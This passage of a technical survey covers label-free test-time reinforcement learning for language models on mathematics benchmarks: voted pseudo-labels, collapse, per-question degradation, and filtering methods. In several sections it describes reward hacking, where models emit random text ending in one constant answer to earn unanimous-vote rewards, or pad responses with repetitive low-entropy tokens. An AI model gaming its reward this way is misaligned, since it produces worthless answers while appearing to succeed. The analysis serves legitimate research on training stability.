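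In both families, the model with the higher initial entropy collapsed sooner, even though a model with varied answers has more to explore. High initial entropy is therefore no sign that a model is ready for the loop, and may simply mean that the model has no settled way of solving the problems.

### The rise and the fall

On a large training set, a run that will collapse looks good at first. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, voted rewards initially matched or beat true answers in the accuracy they produced on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Later, accuracy and reward accuracy fell while agreement among the rollouts kept rising. The training reward rose steadily throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the collapse.

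Shafayat and colleagues saw a more abrupt collapse in a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems in turn, with 32 rollouts per question. At its best, the model roughly doubled its average accuracy on three benchmarks it had not trained on. On DAPO, it reached about 75% of the level eventually reached by training on true answers. Accuracy then collapsed, and at the same point the voted reward jumped and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

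That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because if every response to every question ends in "1", every vote is unanimous and every response gets a reward of 1. Solving every problem correctly every time would earn the same reward, but is far harder to learn than giving the same answer to every question. The convergence theorem in the previous section doesn't predict a shared answer, because it treats each question separately and keeps each question's original majority. The shared answer has to spread through the weights that questions have in common, much as one common parameter pushed every question towards the same answer in Ding's toy model.

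Giving a constant answer can only succeed if the labels change along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues therefore produced all the labels in advance with the original model, which made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy. But fixed labels don't always prevent failure. In the experiment described earlier, He and colleagues used fixed labels with a smaller model and only eight votes per label, and accuracy on AIME and AMC fell to zero.

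The difficulty of the training problems also affects when a model collapses. On MATH, which is easier than DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse only after more than two passes through 12,000 training problems. When they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, the model kept improving over three passes.

#### Tuning

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning. They varied four settings of the voting loop, one at a time:

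- A sampling temperature of 1.0 worked best. At 0.6 and 0.8 the model settled on answers too quickly, and at 1.2 it stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak.
- With 32 rollouts per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With 8 or 4 it lasted through one full pass over the data, about 270 steps.
- A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.
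- Mini-batches of one question led to a collapse within 20 steps. A single update on the whole batch of 64 was the most stable choice.

The result for rollouts is the most surprising, because more votes make a label more reliable. He et al. explain that more votes also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. In a small sample, a runner-up sometimes wins the vote, which slows the sharpening, but this rarely happens in a large one.

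They attribute the mini-batch result to stale rewards, because after the first few updates in a step, the remaining rewards come from an older version of the model. A simpler possibility is that the early collapse partly reflects how much training had already taken place. Sixty-four mini-batches per step normally mean 64 updates, so 20 steps contain 1,280.

Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes over the data. They take this as a sign that the limit is fundamental. The evidence supports them for this model and large training sets, but their own results with 128 questions or fewer show that the limit doesn't apply everywhere. Most of the gain also comes early, so a short run can stop before the model collapses.

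A few problems with known answers make it easier to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every benchmark they checked. They set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with answers, and this was enough to pick a stopping point close to the best one for every benchmark.

### Different rewards fail differently

The shared final answer is a typical failure of voting. To see how other intrinsic rewards fail, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five of them, each with its own tuned settings:

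| Reward | How the model fails | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | accuracy declines gradually | agreement keeps rising |
| Self-certainty | accuracy declines gradually, after small gains | hardly any |
| Sequence probability | answers become too short | response length drops |
| Token entropy | text becomes repetitive | entropy drops while responses fill with repeated text |
| Trajectory entropy | text becomes repetitive | entropy drops while responses fill with repeated text |

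Sequence probability favours short responses, while entropy rewards can favour long, repetitive ones because they average over all tokens. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the model is almost certain to repeat it, so the repeated tokens have almost no entropy. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 800 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to 0.11, and the reward rises from −0.5 to −0.11 without any change to the solution.

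Voting and self-certainty were the most stable, and neither collapsed within one pass over the data. Voting depends only on final answers, so the model gains nothing by padding or shortening the text. Self-certainty was very insensitive to the number of rollouts and mini-batch size, but the model also learned little from it, which may partly explain its stability.

A sign that is useful for one reward can mislead for another. Falling response length is a warning when the reward is sequence probability, but with voted rewards, Zuo and colleagues saw responses to level 1 problems become 73% shorter while accuracy nearly tripled. Entropy is also hard to interpret. It normally falls during successful training, and it stayed high in Zuo and colleagues' failed AIME runs. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model also produced high-entropy text, because only its final answers had become predictable.

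### Following each question

None of these signs would show that a model has lost the right answer to one question while learning the right answers to others. Lin and colleagues looked for such losses by tracking every problem through TTRL training, using three models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B) and four mathematics benchmarks.

For each problem, they compared the fraction of correct responses over the first three checkpoints with that over the last five. Across all three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, they classed 44.5% of problems as reliably right throughout, 21.6% as "degraded" and only 0.7% as "learned". They conclude that most of TTRL's gains are sharpening, and that about 31 problems degrade for every one the model learns.

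#### What "degraded" means

The main text describes degraded problems as going from correct to incorrect. The definitions in the appendix are looser:

| Category | Correct responses at the start | Correct responses at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | at least 70% | at least 60% |
| Degraded | at least 50% | more than 20 points lower |
| Learned | under 15% | at least 50% |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to 70% | more than 15 points lower |
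| Marginal stable | 15% to 70% | anything better than that |
| Always wrong | under 15% | under 50% |

The ratio of 31 to 1 compares a fairly broad kind of loss with a narrow kind of gain. A problem that falls from 95% to 59% counts as degraded, although a vote would still get it right. But a problem that rises from 20% to 100% is classed as "marginal stable" instead of learned, and the appendix describes that category as showing no significant change.

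Even so, most of the losses were severe. On MATH-500, the degraded problems lost an average of 63 points with Llama and 57 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The overall figure of 21.6% comes mostly from one model:

| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Learned | Pass@1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 12.0% | 1.2% | 20.6 → 31.3 |
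| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.7 → 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 1.2% | 0.0% | 43.6 → 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9 → 89.1 |

Testing three models on the 530 problems in MATH-500 and AIME 2025 gives 1,590 cases. About 343 of these are degraded, and 269 of those come from Llama on MATH-500. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B degraded on four problems (0.8%) and learned two (0.4%). It gained 36 points, almost entirely on problems that don't meet the definition of "learned". Lin and colleagues would call this sharpening, but it is a large improvement for a user who wants one reliable answer.

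The Llama result also contains a discrepancy. A degraded problem that lost 63 points can end with at most 37% correct responses. Even if every other category ends with the highest accuracy that its definition and average change allow, the model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 is about 31%, but Lin and colleagues report a final pass@1 of 52.1%. These two figures can't both describe the same model under the same conditions. Until someone explains the gap, the 53.8% figure is best treated as an upper estimate of the damage.

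#### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues also looked at when the right answers disappeared. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or partly losing, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. They call the early period, while the right answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*. It lasted about the first third of the run on MATH-500 and closed sooner on AIME. Problems that had degraded rarely recovered. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that decided questions did not change again.

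They propose using the flip rate to detect this window, and measure it across all problems at each step and, for a single problem, over the last five steps. The flip rate rises early in training, while no single answer dominates, and drops as one answer takes over. In their plots, the drop comes before accuracy visibly falls. For Llama on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped.

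The flip rate therefore gives some warning of what is about to happen, but it only shows that a question is being decided, not which answer is winning. Suppose two questions have these majority answers over six steps, and the right answer is 24 in both cases:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 24 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Question B | 18 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

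Questions A and B both have a flip rate of 2/5, and both rates will fall to zero if nothing changes, even though A is a success and B is a failure.

The warning can also come late or not at all. On about 70% of degraded problems, the wrong answer already had at least half of the votes in the early phase of training. If a wrong answer wins every vote from the start, the flip rate is zero throughout. The evidence that a falling flip rate predicts damage comes from the order of events in averaged curves, so we can't tell much from it about how often the signal would raise a false alarm on a single question. Lin and colleagues nonetheless use the signal in TTRL-Guard, a method that adjusts training when the flip rate changes.

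### Are small test sets safe?

Lin and colleagues find that test-time training on small sets turns right answers into wrong ones without obvious signs, while He and colleagues consider it safe. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measure. He and colleagues use average accuracy on the training questions and other benchmarks to judge whether the model as a whole still works, whereas Lin and colleagues look at what happened to each question.

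The stable runs of He and colleagues were not especially safe by the second standard. With 32 questions, agreement approached 100%, but accuracy on the training questions stayed below about 30% in all their runs of this kind. The model must have settled on wrong answers to most of the 32 questions. This doesn't prove that training did damage, since the model may never have had a good chance of getting them right, but it shows that a run can avoid collapse and still produce mostly wrong answers.

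The two groups also worked with sets of different sizes. MATH-500, where Lin and colleagues found most of the damage, has 500 problems, close to the size of the 512-question subsets on which He and colleagues' runs always collapsed. Lin and colleagues found much less damage on small benchmarks. On AMC, Llama degraded on 12.0% of problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only one problem. On AIME, one problem is 3.3% of the total, so the percentages there mean little.

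Training length and settings probably contributed as well. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes over MATH-500 and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 52.1%. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes and raised it from the same starting accuracy to 61.6%. Lin and colleagues also updated the weights after every question, the setting with which He and colleagues saw the fastest collapse. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the same Llama model stopped solving about 10% of the MATH-500 problems it had initially solved, a much smaller loss than 53.8%.

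The evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper makes. With about a hundred questions or fewer and a run of a few hundred steps, the whole model seems unlikely to collapse. That is reassuring for someone who wants a generally better model, but not for someone who needs the answers to those particular questions, especially with a weak model and questions of middling difficulty. Anyone who needs those answers should keep the original model's votes for comparison.

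### Signals that need no answer key

| Signal | What it can show | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | how far the answers to a question have converged; a sudden jump on all questions suggests a collapse | it rises in good runs too, and it approached 100% when He and colleagues trained on 32 wrong majorities |
| Flip rate | whether a question is still undecided | it falls whichever answer wins, and it is zero from the start if a wrong answer has no rival |
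| Token entropy | whether the model is becoming more certain of its wording | it also falls in healthy runs, and the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues wrote high-entropy text |
| Response length | a drift towards very short answers or endless repetition | successful training also shortens responses, as Zuo and colleagues found |
| KL divergence from the original model | how far the model has moved overall | it may jump only when the collapse is already under way, and it can stay low while single questions settle on wrong answers |
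| The same final answer to unrelated questions | a collapse into one template answer | it appears late, and it means little on multiple-choice tests, where many questions share the same correct letter |

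## Filtering and weighting doubtful pseudo-labels

When a pseudo-label produced by a vote is doubtful, the system can drop the question, give it less weight, or learn only from the answers that are probably wrong. Most of these choices depend on the vote share, which on average is a useful guide to whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* sampled 64 responses per question and found that frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either.

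A filter exchanges coverage (the fraction of questions that keep a label) for purity (the fraction of those labels that are right). The exchange can go badly. Suppose three questions have winning vote shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.35, and the second winner is wrong. The table shows the total upward push per rollout that GRPO gives each winner, √(f(1 − f)) for a vote share f:

| Question | Vote share | Label | No filter | Threshold of 0.5 | Weighted by vote share |
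|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | right | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.80 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.35 | right | 0.48 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Total towards right answers | | | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Total towards wrong answers | | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The threshold drops question 3, whose label is right, and keeps question 2, whose label is wrong. The share of correct labels falls from two thirds to a half, and the push towards wrong answers becomes larger than the push towards right ones. Weighting does less harm here because question 3 still contributes to training. A threshold of 0.85 would remove the wrong label, but it would leave only question 1, which the model already answers correctly nine times out of ten. No threshold can drop question 2 and keep both of the others, because a decisive majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

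### Strict positive labels and cautious negative ones

SCRL (selective-complementary reinforcement learning), the method from Yan and colleagues, has separate rules for rewarding and penalising answers. The most frequent answer gets a positive label only if its vote share p₁ is large enough and far enough ahead of the runner-up's share p₂:

p₁ ≥ 0.375 and p₁ − p₂ > 0.125.

With 64 votes, the winner needs at least 24 votes and a lead of at least nine. If it falls short, no answer gets a positive label. An answer a gets a negative label if it is rare and the model was unusually uncertain while producing it:

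p(a) < 0.125 and H(a) ≥ H̄.

H(a) is the average token entropy of the responses that end in a, and H̄ is the average over all responses to the question. The entropy condition spares rare answers that the model reached with some confidence, because a few of them may be right. Each response then receives the reward

R = p(a)·[a is positive] + (p(a) − 0.125)·[a is negative] − 0.1·(H(a) − H̄),

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

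Take a question whose right answer is 7. Of 16 rollouts, five end in 5, four end in 7 and the other seven all give different answers. The winner has 31% of the votes, so there is no positive label. Suppose that four of the seven single answers meet the entropy condition and become negative. Leaving out the small entropy term, GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| | 5 (wrong) | 7 (right) | Three other answers | Four negative answers |
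|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | +1.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| SCRL | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The right answer now gains instead of losing. But GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a question, so penalising four rollouts rewards the other twelve, including the five that end in the wrong answer. SCRL therefore still gives positive reinforcement here, although its description suggests that it withholds it.

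With four options and votes of 34%, 30%, 20% and 16%, it can easily happen that no answer gets a label of either kind. Only the entropy term then distinguishes the responses. The same normalisation divides this term by the standard deviation, which enlarges it to the usual size, so the model trains on its own confidence. On GPQA, the four-option science test, SCRL gained almost nothing over TTRL for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (25.4% against 25.5% with 32 votes, and 26.0% against 25.5% with 64).

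#### Results and ablations

Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time for Qwen2.5-3B, with 32 votes per question:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| No strict rule for positive labels | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| No negative labels | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| No entropy condition | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 5.1 | 39.8 |

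The model did slightly worse on AIME 2025 after training with the strict filter and no negative labels than it did with no training. The filter had apparently left too little to learn from, and the negative labels supplied the missing signal. The filter made almost no difference on AMC, which is easier. With 480 sampled answers on AIME, 8.4% is about 40 correct answers and 2.6% is about 12.

For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL raised the average over five benchmarks from TTRL's 41.6% to 49.3%. Most of that gain came from Minerva, where TTRL broke down. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 2.8 points with 32 votes and 1.9 with 64. The gain should shrink with more votes, because a larger sample already removes some of the errors that the filter targets.

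Yan and colleagues also report that the negative labels were almost always correct on AMC. High accuracy is easy to achieve by picking out rare answers, because if a question has 15 different answers, at least 14 are wrong. The ablation is better evidence that these labels are useful.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to the choice of responses. Its method uses 64 rollouts for the vote and trains on 32 of them. At most half of the 32 give the winning answer, and the rest give the rarest answers. If the winner has 20 votes, the runner-up 15 and rare answers 29, the method trains on 16 winning and 16 rare responses and excludes the runner-up. TTRL would penalise the runner-up, even though a strong runner-up may well be right.

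This selection alone raised average accuracy by 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 3.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but lowered it by 0.3 for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper's largest improvement, 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, came from another stage, in which the trained model votes over 128 new responses per question and then fine-tunes on some of those that agree. That stage added 0.1 points for each of the other two models.

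### Penalising disagreement

When a vote is wrong, many of the rollouts that disagree with it are wrong too, so penalising them may be reasonable whatever the right answer is. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this observation. It reports that while Qwen3-1.7B was training on AIME 2026, the pseudo-label was wrong for about 85% of the questions, but about 79% of the disagreeing rollouts on those questions were also wrong.

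TTPO (test-time policy optimization) penalises the disagreeing rollouts with GRPO and uses a different kind of training, self-distillation, for the agreeing ones. Qwen3 models can write a long chain of reasoning before answering ("thinking mode") or skip it. TTPO takes its rollouts from the model with thinking switched off. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the teacher, with thinking switched on and the pseudo-label in its prompt as a reference solution. The teacher computes its next-token probabilities at each position of an agreeing rollout, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The total loss is the average over rollouts of

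agreeing: (1/T) Σₜ w(t) KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)
disagreeing: −0.1 · (A/T) Σₜ m(t) log pₜ(yₜ),

where qₜ and pₜ are the teacher's and student's distributions, T is the number of tokens and A is the rollout's negative GRPO advantage. The weight w(t) is small where the student is both certain and already in agreement with the teacher. The mask m(t) limits the penalty to half of the tokens, mainly improbable ones that appear where the student was otherwise confident. This protects ordinary correct steps in a failed solution. Of 64 rollouts per question, TTPO trains on four that agree and four that disagree, choosing the shortest, and only on their first 1,024 tokens.

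#### How safe the penalty is

The 79% figure warrants the same caution as the "lucky hits" in TTRL, since penalising a weak model's rollouts at random would also be right most of the time. When a question's label is wrong, every rollout that agrees with it is wrong, while about 21% of those that disagree are right, so the penalty falls on the only group that contains any right answers.

GRPO limits the damage from a wrong pseudo-label when its vote share is low, because the penalty for disagreeing rollouts is then small. It doesn't protect against a wrong answer with 90% of the votes.

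#### Where the gain comes from

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained on three recent mathematics competitions and tested on the same problems with thinking switched on. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Unadapted | TTRL | Self-distillation from one greedy answer | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 63.0 | 63.7 | 65.3 |

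TTPO scores highest for every model. Both the TTPO and TTRL scores are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best checkpoint in each run, and choosing that checkpoint requires the correct answers.

The ablations suggest that the pseudo-label contributed little to the distillation. In a run on separate training problems, TTPO raised Qwen3-1.7B from 37.8% to 46.5% on AIME 2026. When the teacher received no answer, the score still reached 45.8%. The vote still sorted the rollouts in that version, but most of the gain evidently came from teaching the model's quick mode to imitate its slower one. That requires a model with both modes, and TTRL doesn't use this source of information.

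When the model trained on AIME 2026 itself, distilling only the agreeing rollouts gave 46.7%. Adding the penalty raised this to 48.9%, a difference of about eight of 360 sampled answers. Rewarding the agreeing rollouts with GRPO instead of distilling them left the model at 37.2%, slightly below its starting point. Avoiding a direct reward for doubtful winners therefore helps a lot, and the penalty probably adds a small improvement.

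Wang, Lu and colleagues also replaced the pseudo-labels with the true answers, and TTPO did worse. They explain that on hard problems hardly any rollouts match the true answer, so there is little to distil and the penalties shrink almost to zero. A steady supply of training signal mattered more than fully correct labels, at least in a method that relies so heavily on imitation.

### Less weight instead of exclusion

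A softer method keeps every question but adjusts how much each vote counts. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, treat every sampled answer as a possible label. They compute the GRPO loss once for each answer and add the losses with weights that rise with vote share. Suppose eight rollouts end in 5 four times, in 7 three times and in 1 once. If the weights equal the vote shares (the paper uses a steeper curve), each rollout's combined advantage is:

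| Final answer | Votes | Plain majority vote | Weighted over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | +1.00 | +0.16 |
| 7 | 3 | −1.00 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.00 | −0.46 |

The winning answer still gains, but the close runner-up is almost unaffected. If even the most frequent answer has too few votes, RESTRAIN sets all the rewards to zero and gives every rollout the same negative advantage. Unlike the penalties in SCRL, these don't add up to zero within the question, so the update discourages everything the model tried. Each question also gets a fixed overall weight based on the original model's vote share, so growing agreement during training can't increase it. Yu and colleagues report that fixed weights worked better than weights updated during training.

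The main RESTRAIN experiments trained models on a separate set of 14,000 DAPO problems, not at test time. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on six other benchmarks was 38.0% before training, 42.2% after training with TTRL, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with true answers. About 40% of RESTRAIN's advantage over TTRL came from one benchmark of science and mathematics questions, but RESTRAIN was ahead on all six. In a test-time comparison by Yan and colleagues using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RESTRAIN scored higher than SCRL on AMC (40.0% against 36.1%) but lower on AIME 2024 (16.7% against 21.9%).

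#### Preference pairs

Wang and colleagues, who divided the vote's error into a wrong population majority and sampling variation, designed their method for the second part. PC-Dr.DPO (prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO) builds on direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses instead of rewards. Each pair consists of a winner y_w, whose answer matches the pseudo-label, and a loser y_l, whose answer doesn't. For each pair, the method computes

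ν = σ(0.1 · [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model has not moved from the reference policy, ν is 0.5. It rises as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. Ordinary DPO minimises the average of −log ν.

PC-Dr.DPO samples 32 rollouts per question, forms eight pairs and minimises

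−β log( (1/8) Σᵢ νᵢ^(1/β) ), with β = 2 × vote share.

Pair i has a weight in the gradient proportional to νᵢ^(1/β). A low vote share makes β small, which shifts weight to pairs that already have a high ν. These pairs produce smaller updates, so doubtful questions should change the model less.

However, a question whose label won a quarter of the votes still counts nearly as much as one whose label won nine tenths. For two pairs with ν of 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 56% and 44% at a vote share of 0.9, and 69% and 31% at 0.25. The paper's upper bound on the size of the update falls by only about 6%. The reference policy also resets to the current model at every adaptation step, so every ν starts at 0.5 and the first update doesn't depend on β at all.

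Even so, replacing the adjustable β with a constant lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. The drop on AMC is surprisingly large for such a mild change, and AMC has only 83 problems, so the result should be checked on other models.

The method also weights the vote. It scores each response by how much the previous update raised its log-probability, adds up the scores for each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With an ordinary vote, accuracy was 44.6% on AMC and 71.4% on MATH-500.

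#### A cache against forgetting

When all 32 rollouts agree, there are no losers and so no pairs. PC-Dr.DPO stores the responses the first time this happens. If a later vote on the same question picks a different answer, the method discards the new pairs and fine-tunes on the stored responses instead:

L_cache = −(1/|C|) Σ_{y in C} log π(y | x),

where C is the set of stored responses to question x. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, final accuracy was 58.4% with the cache and 56.3% without it. TTRL reached 57.4%, so in this case the method needed the cache to come out ahead. The cache protects whatever answer first became unanimous. If that answer was wrong, the cache works against any later correction.

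#### The count of 24 out of 30

Wang and colleagues compared their method with TTRL and two others on five models and six benchmarks. They report that it matched or beat the best competitor in 24 of 30 settings. It won 18 of those 24 and tied four, and in the other two every method collapsed. Many of the wins are narrow. On MATH-500, the method beat TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

PC-Dr.DPO's clearest advantage was on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, where several competing methods left the model far less accurate than it was before adaptation. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 39.5% before adaptation, 10.9% after TTRL and 45.3% after PC-Dr.DPO. Wang and colleagues scored the final checkpoint of every run rather than the best one, which is fairer because someone without the correct answers can't tell which checkpoint is best.

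### Choosing questions before the vote

All of these methods generate dozens of rollouts before deciding how far to trust a question. *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026) chooses the questions before that stage, using a single response to each. It first runs the model on known right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions, and takes the average difference in internal activations between the two as a direction associated with correctness. For each test question, it then calculates the cosine between that direction and the activations at the end of the model's response.

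Questions with a higher cosine tend to be easier for the model. SelectTTRL ranks the test questions by cosine and trains only on those between the 25th and 60th percentiles, on the reasoning that the model has little to learn from the easiest questions and will produce unreliable labels for the hardest. The method needs answers for the calibration set but not for the test questions.

Li and colleagues compared this with TTRL on all the questions and on a random 35% of them. Averaging the pass@1 figures for the six benchmarks gives:

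| Model | All questions | Random 35% | SelectTTRL's 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

The selection recovers a little under half of what random selection loses. With Qwen3-8B, its pass@1 was below that of full TTRL on every benchmark, although it sometimes did better on greedy answers or majority votes. The method drops 65% of the questions, but the model generated only 18.4% fewer tokens and training steps took only 6.5% less time, a saving of about two hours in total over the six benchmarks. Li and colleagues kept the training budget fixed when they compared ways of selecting questions, so the remaining questions probably came up more often. The method is hard to recommend for savings this small, but the cosine does contain some information about which questions are worth training on.

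### Setting a threshold without labels

Papers on label-free training often choose their thresholds with labels. Yan and colleagues used one set of thresholds for all their experiments, but they compared alternatives by accuracy on the test benchmarks. Raising the minimum vote share from 0.25 to 0.375 increased Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 19.0% to 22.8%. Requiring a lead of 0.125 instead of none increased it from 18.8% to 22.8%. On AMC, a smaller lead of 0.0625 worked slightly better. Harder questions seem to need stricter thresholds, but someone without labels doesn't know exactly how hard the questions are.

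A practitioner can measure whether a vote would come out the same way again without knowing the correct answers. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) compared votes before and after pruning, which stops unpromising rollouts to save computation. Pruning changed the final answer in 0.2% of cases when the winner had more than half of 32 votes, and in 49.1% when it had less than a quarter. A practitioner could run a similar check by splitting each question's rollouts into two halves and finding the vote share above which the halves nearly always agree.

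A threshold that suits 64 rollouts should be stricter for 32, because a smaller vote is more likely to pick the wrong leader. Suppose the model's two most likely answers have true probabilities of 37.5% and 25%, at the edge of SCRL's rule. The runner-up would win the vote about 10% of the time with 64 rollouts and about 18% of the time with 32. These filters address only sampling variation, so question 2 in the opening example would still pass.

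As training makes the model's answers converge, more questions pass the same threshold. Yan and colleagues saw the share of positive labels rise during their runs. Some of the new labels will be right because the model has improved, and others will be wrong answers that have gained votes. Using the original model's votes to decide, as RESTRAIN does for its question weights, prevents this drift but also ignores real improvement. If a few known answers are available, it makes sense to use them to compare two or three thresholds.

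### The cost of dropping hard questions

A strict filter keeps mostly questions that the model can already answer. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, training only on questions with a high vote share gave an average accuracy of 42.8%, barely more than the 42.2% from training on everything. Filtering may still help stability, since Shafayat and colleagues avoided a collapse by training on easy problems.

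Training only on selected questions lowers accuracy most when the test set is mostly hard questions. With SelectTTRL, Qwen3-8B scored 19.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 23.5% after training on all 30 problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 12.1% and 16.5%. Answers to the excluded questions can still improve because the model uses the same weights for every question, as happened for some questions in T-SAS, but evidently not enough to make up the difference.

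Vote share can also be low for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. With Qwen2.5-3B on Minerva, SCRL scored 29.5%, while TTRL scored 31.6% with 32 votes and 33.5% with 64. Yan and colleagues attribute SCRL's lower score partly to the model's limited knowledge of physics and partly to the form of the answers. Numerical answers can differ in rounding or notation, which splits the vote as "1937" and "in 1937" did in the bridge example. If 20 of 64 rollouts give 0.33 and 12 give 1/3, neither form reaches the required 24 votes, though together they have 32. Merging equivalent answers before measuring the vote share would recover such questions without lowering the threshold for the rest.

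## Checking the vote against a second source

A filter on vote share can't remove a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin. To catch one, the system needs a second source of information about the answer, and that source helps only if it is wrong on different questions than the vote is.

Suppose the vote and a second check each give the wrong answer to 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of questions. If they always fail together, both are wrong on 30%, and the second check adds nothing. In between, the figure is 9% + 21% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The table shows what happens if each question has two possible answers and the system trains only where the two checks agree:

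| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 59.5% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Questions kept | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 16% | 25% | 30% |

With more possible answers, two independent mistakes would often differ, so even fewer wrong labels would get through.

Full independence is hard to achieve, because some questions are hard for every check. Suppose two checks are each wrong on 10% of the easier half of the questions and 50% of the harder half, and their errors are unrelated within each half. Each check is wrong on 30% of all questions, but both are wrong on 13%, compared with 9% if their errors were fully independent. Checks that come from the same model also share its misconceptions, which raises that figure further.

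### The same model, another view

The least independent second source is the same model processing the question in a different way. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try two versions of this, separately and combined.

Version I rewrites each question with a new setting but the same mathematics, and the model answers each form eight times. The majority answer to the original becomes the pseudo-label for the reworded question, and vice versa. If the majority answer is 18 for the original and 24 for the reworded question, training pushes the model towards 24 on the original and 18 on the reworded one. This makes it harder for an answer that depends on the wording to reinforce itself, though it doesn't determine which answer is right.

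Version II takes its labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes slowly. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label. At each step, its weights become

α × teacher + (1 − α) × student,

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999. On this schedule, the original weights still make up a little under a quarter of the teacher after 300 steps. The delay helps when the student begins to collapse. In one of the paper's examples, a model that trained on its own votes works out the right result, 142, and then gives 0 as its final answer. The student's own vote would reward the 0, while a teacher that lags behind may still vote for 142.

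Most of the experiments used large training sets and were not test-time training. These are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024):

| Model and training set | Plain vote | I: rewording | II: teacher | Both | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
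| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
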